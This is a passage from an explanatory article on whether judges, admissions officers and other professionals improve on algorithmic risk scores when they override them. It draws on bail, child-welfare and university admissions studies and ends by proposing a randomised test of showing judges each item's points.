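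Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. They usually decided before the hearing, from a printed report that also included facts the score did not count, such as details of the charge, homelessness or signs of mental illness.

#### A comparison at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 17% of them misbehave. If only 15% of the 80% with the lowest scores would have misbehaved, the judge has done worse than the algorithm. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but keeps its ranking of defendants would match it exactly. This comparison avoids the problem with the cut-off in the Wisconsin trial.

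The researchers still had to estimate how the people whom judges detained would have behaved if released. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain score. Because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, the researchers could use those judges' cases to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that score went free. Where no judge released everyone, they extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

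Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how the detained people would have behaved if released. The conclusion held when the researchers extended the trend in different ways and used different definitions of misconduct.

They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 750 more people committing misconduct over about three and a half years. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

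#### What the better judges did differently

The better judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar records. Their better results seem to come from how they used facts outside the score.

To test this, the researchers built a model for each group that imitated its release decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so the part of their decisions that the recorded facts couldn't explain must have contained useful information. The other judges did worse than their model, so for them that part was mostly noise.

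Some of the noise had identifiable sources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker ones said they put more on demographic factors such as race. These answers are only suggestive, because people don't always know or admit what influences them.

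A court can't reliably pick out the best judges and let only them override the score, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise, even though their overall share was clearer. Pressure to follow the score may not help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed many more recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits.

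### Other evidence on overrides

Angelova and colleagues cite similar patterns in other professions. In a study of hiring, managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse employees. In research on atrial fibrillation, the condition that CHADS2 was designed for, measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines, and many doctors did no better than random.

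Lee and colleagues describe more encouraging evidence from a child-welfare hotline. Staff there were less likely to follow an algorithm when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is close to Meehl's example, because the staff noticed something wrong in a particular case and acted on it.

Facts that the database leaves out are also common in court. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they collected all the small decision trees that imitated the magistrate's decisions about as well as possible. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't fit any of these trees.

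The researchers then read the records of a sample of those decisions. Every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or case details missing from the database. This suggests that many odd-looking decisions have reasons behind them. The study didn't measure whether the decisions reduced misconduct, so it doesn't show that the reasons were good. Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. If they were all responding to the same useful facts, they would probably agree more often.

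#### Starting from the score, or ignoring it

Some professionals may be ignoring the score rather than adjusting it. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university, in which admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two equally accurate models and chose at random which model's score to show. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. A higher score didn't noticeably improve an applicant's chances, even when the two models strongly disagreed.

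This protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, but it also means the officers didn't reach their final decisions by adjusting the score. University admission has no single correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether ignoring the scores was wise.

Recommendations can influence judges more than scores do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if a released person commits a crime. If so, whether a judge departs from a score depends on both what the judge knows about the defendant and how risky it feels to disagree.

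Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that little evidence shows when overrides help. Professionals should have room to improve on the scores. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial scores had AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.73, so the scores miss much of what separates people who misbehave from people who don't.

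### Whether visible points help

None of these studies compared adjustments to a points score whose formula professionals could see with adjustments to a score whose formula was secret. In Wisconsin, the researchers varied whether the judge saw a score, and in the university experiment they varied which score the officers saw. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city all received the same kind of report, so differences between them can't show what would have happened if the formula had been secret.

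The apartment experiments varied whether people could see a model's weights, but the participants were members of the public with no private information about the apartments. Rudin's claim concerns professionals who have information that isn't in the model. A court could test it by giving all its judges the same score and recommendation, but showing the points for each item to only half of them, chosen at random. Researchers could then compare the misconduct rates of defendants released by each group, at the same release rate. They would need many judges, since Angelova and her colleagues had 62 and still couldn't reliably identify the good ones.
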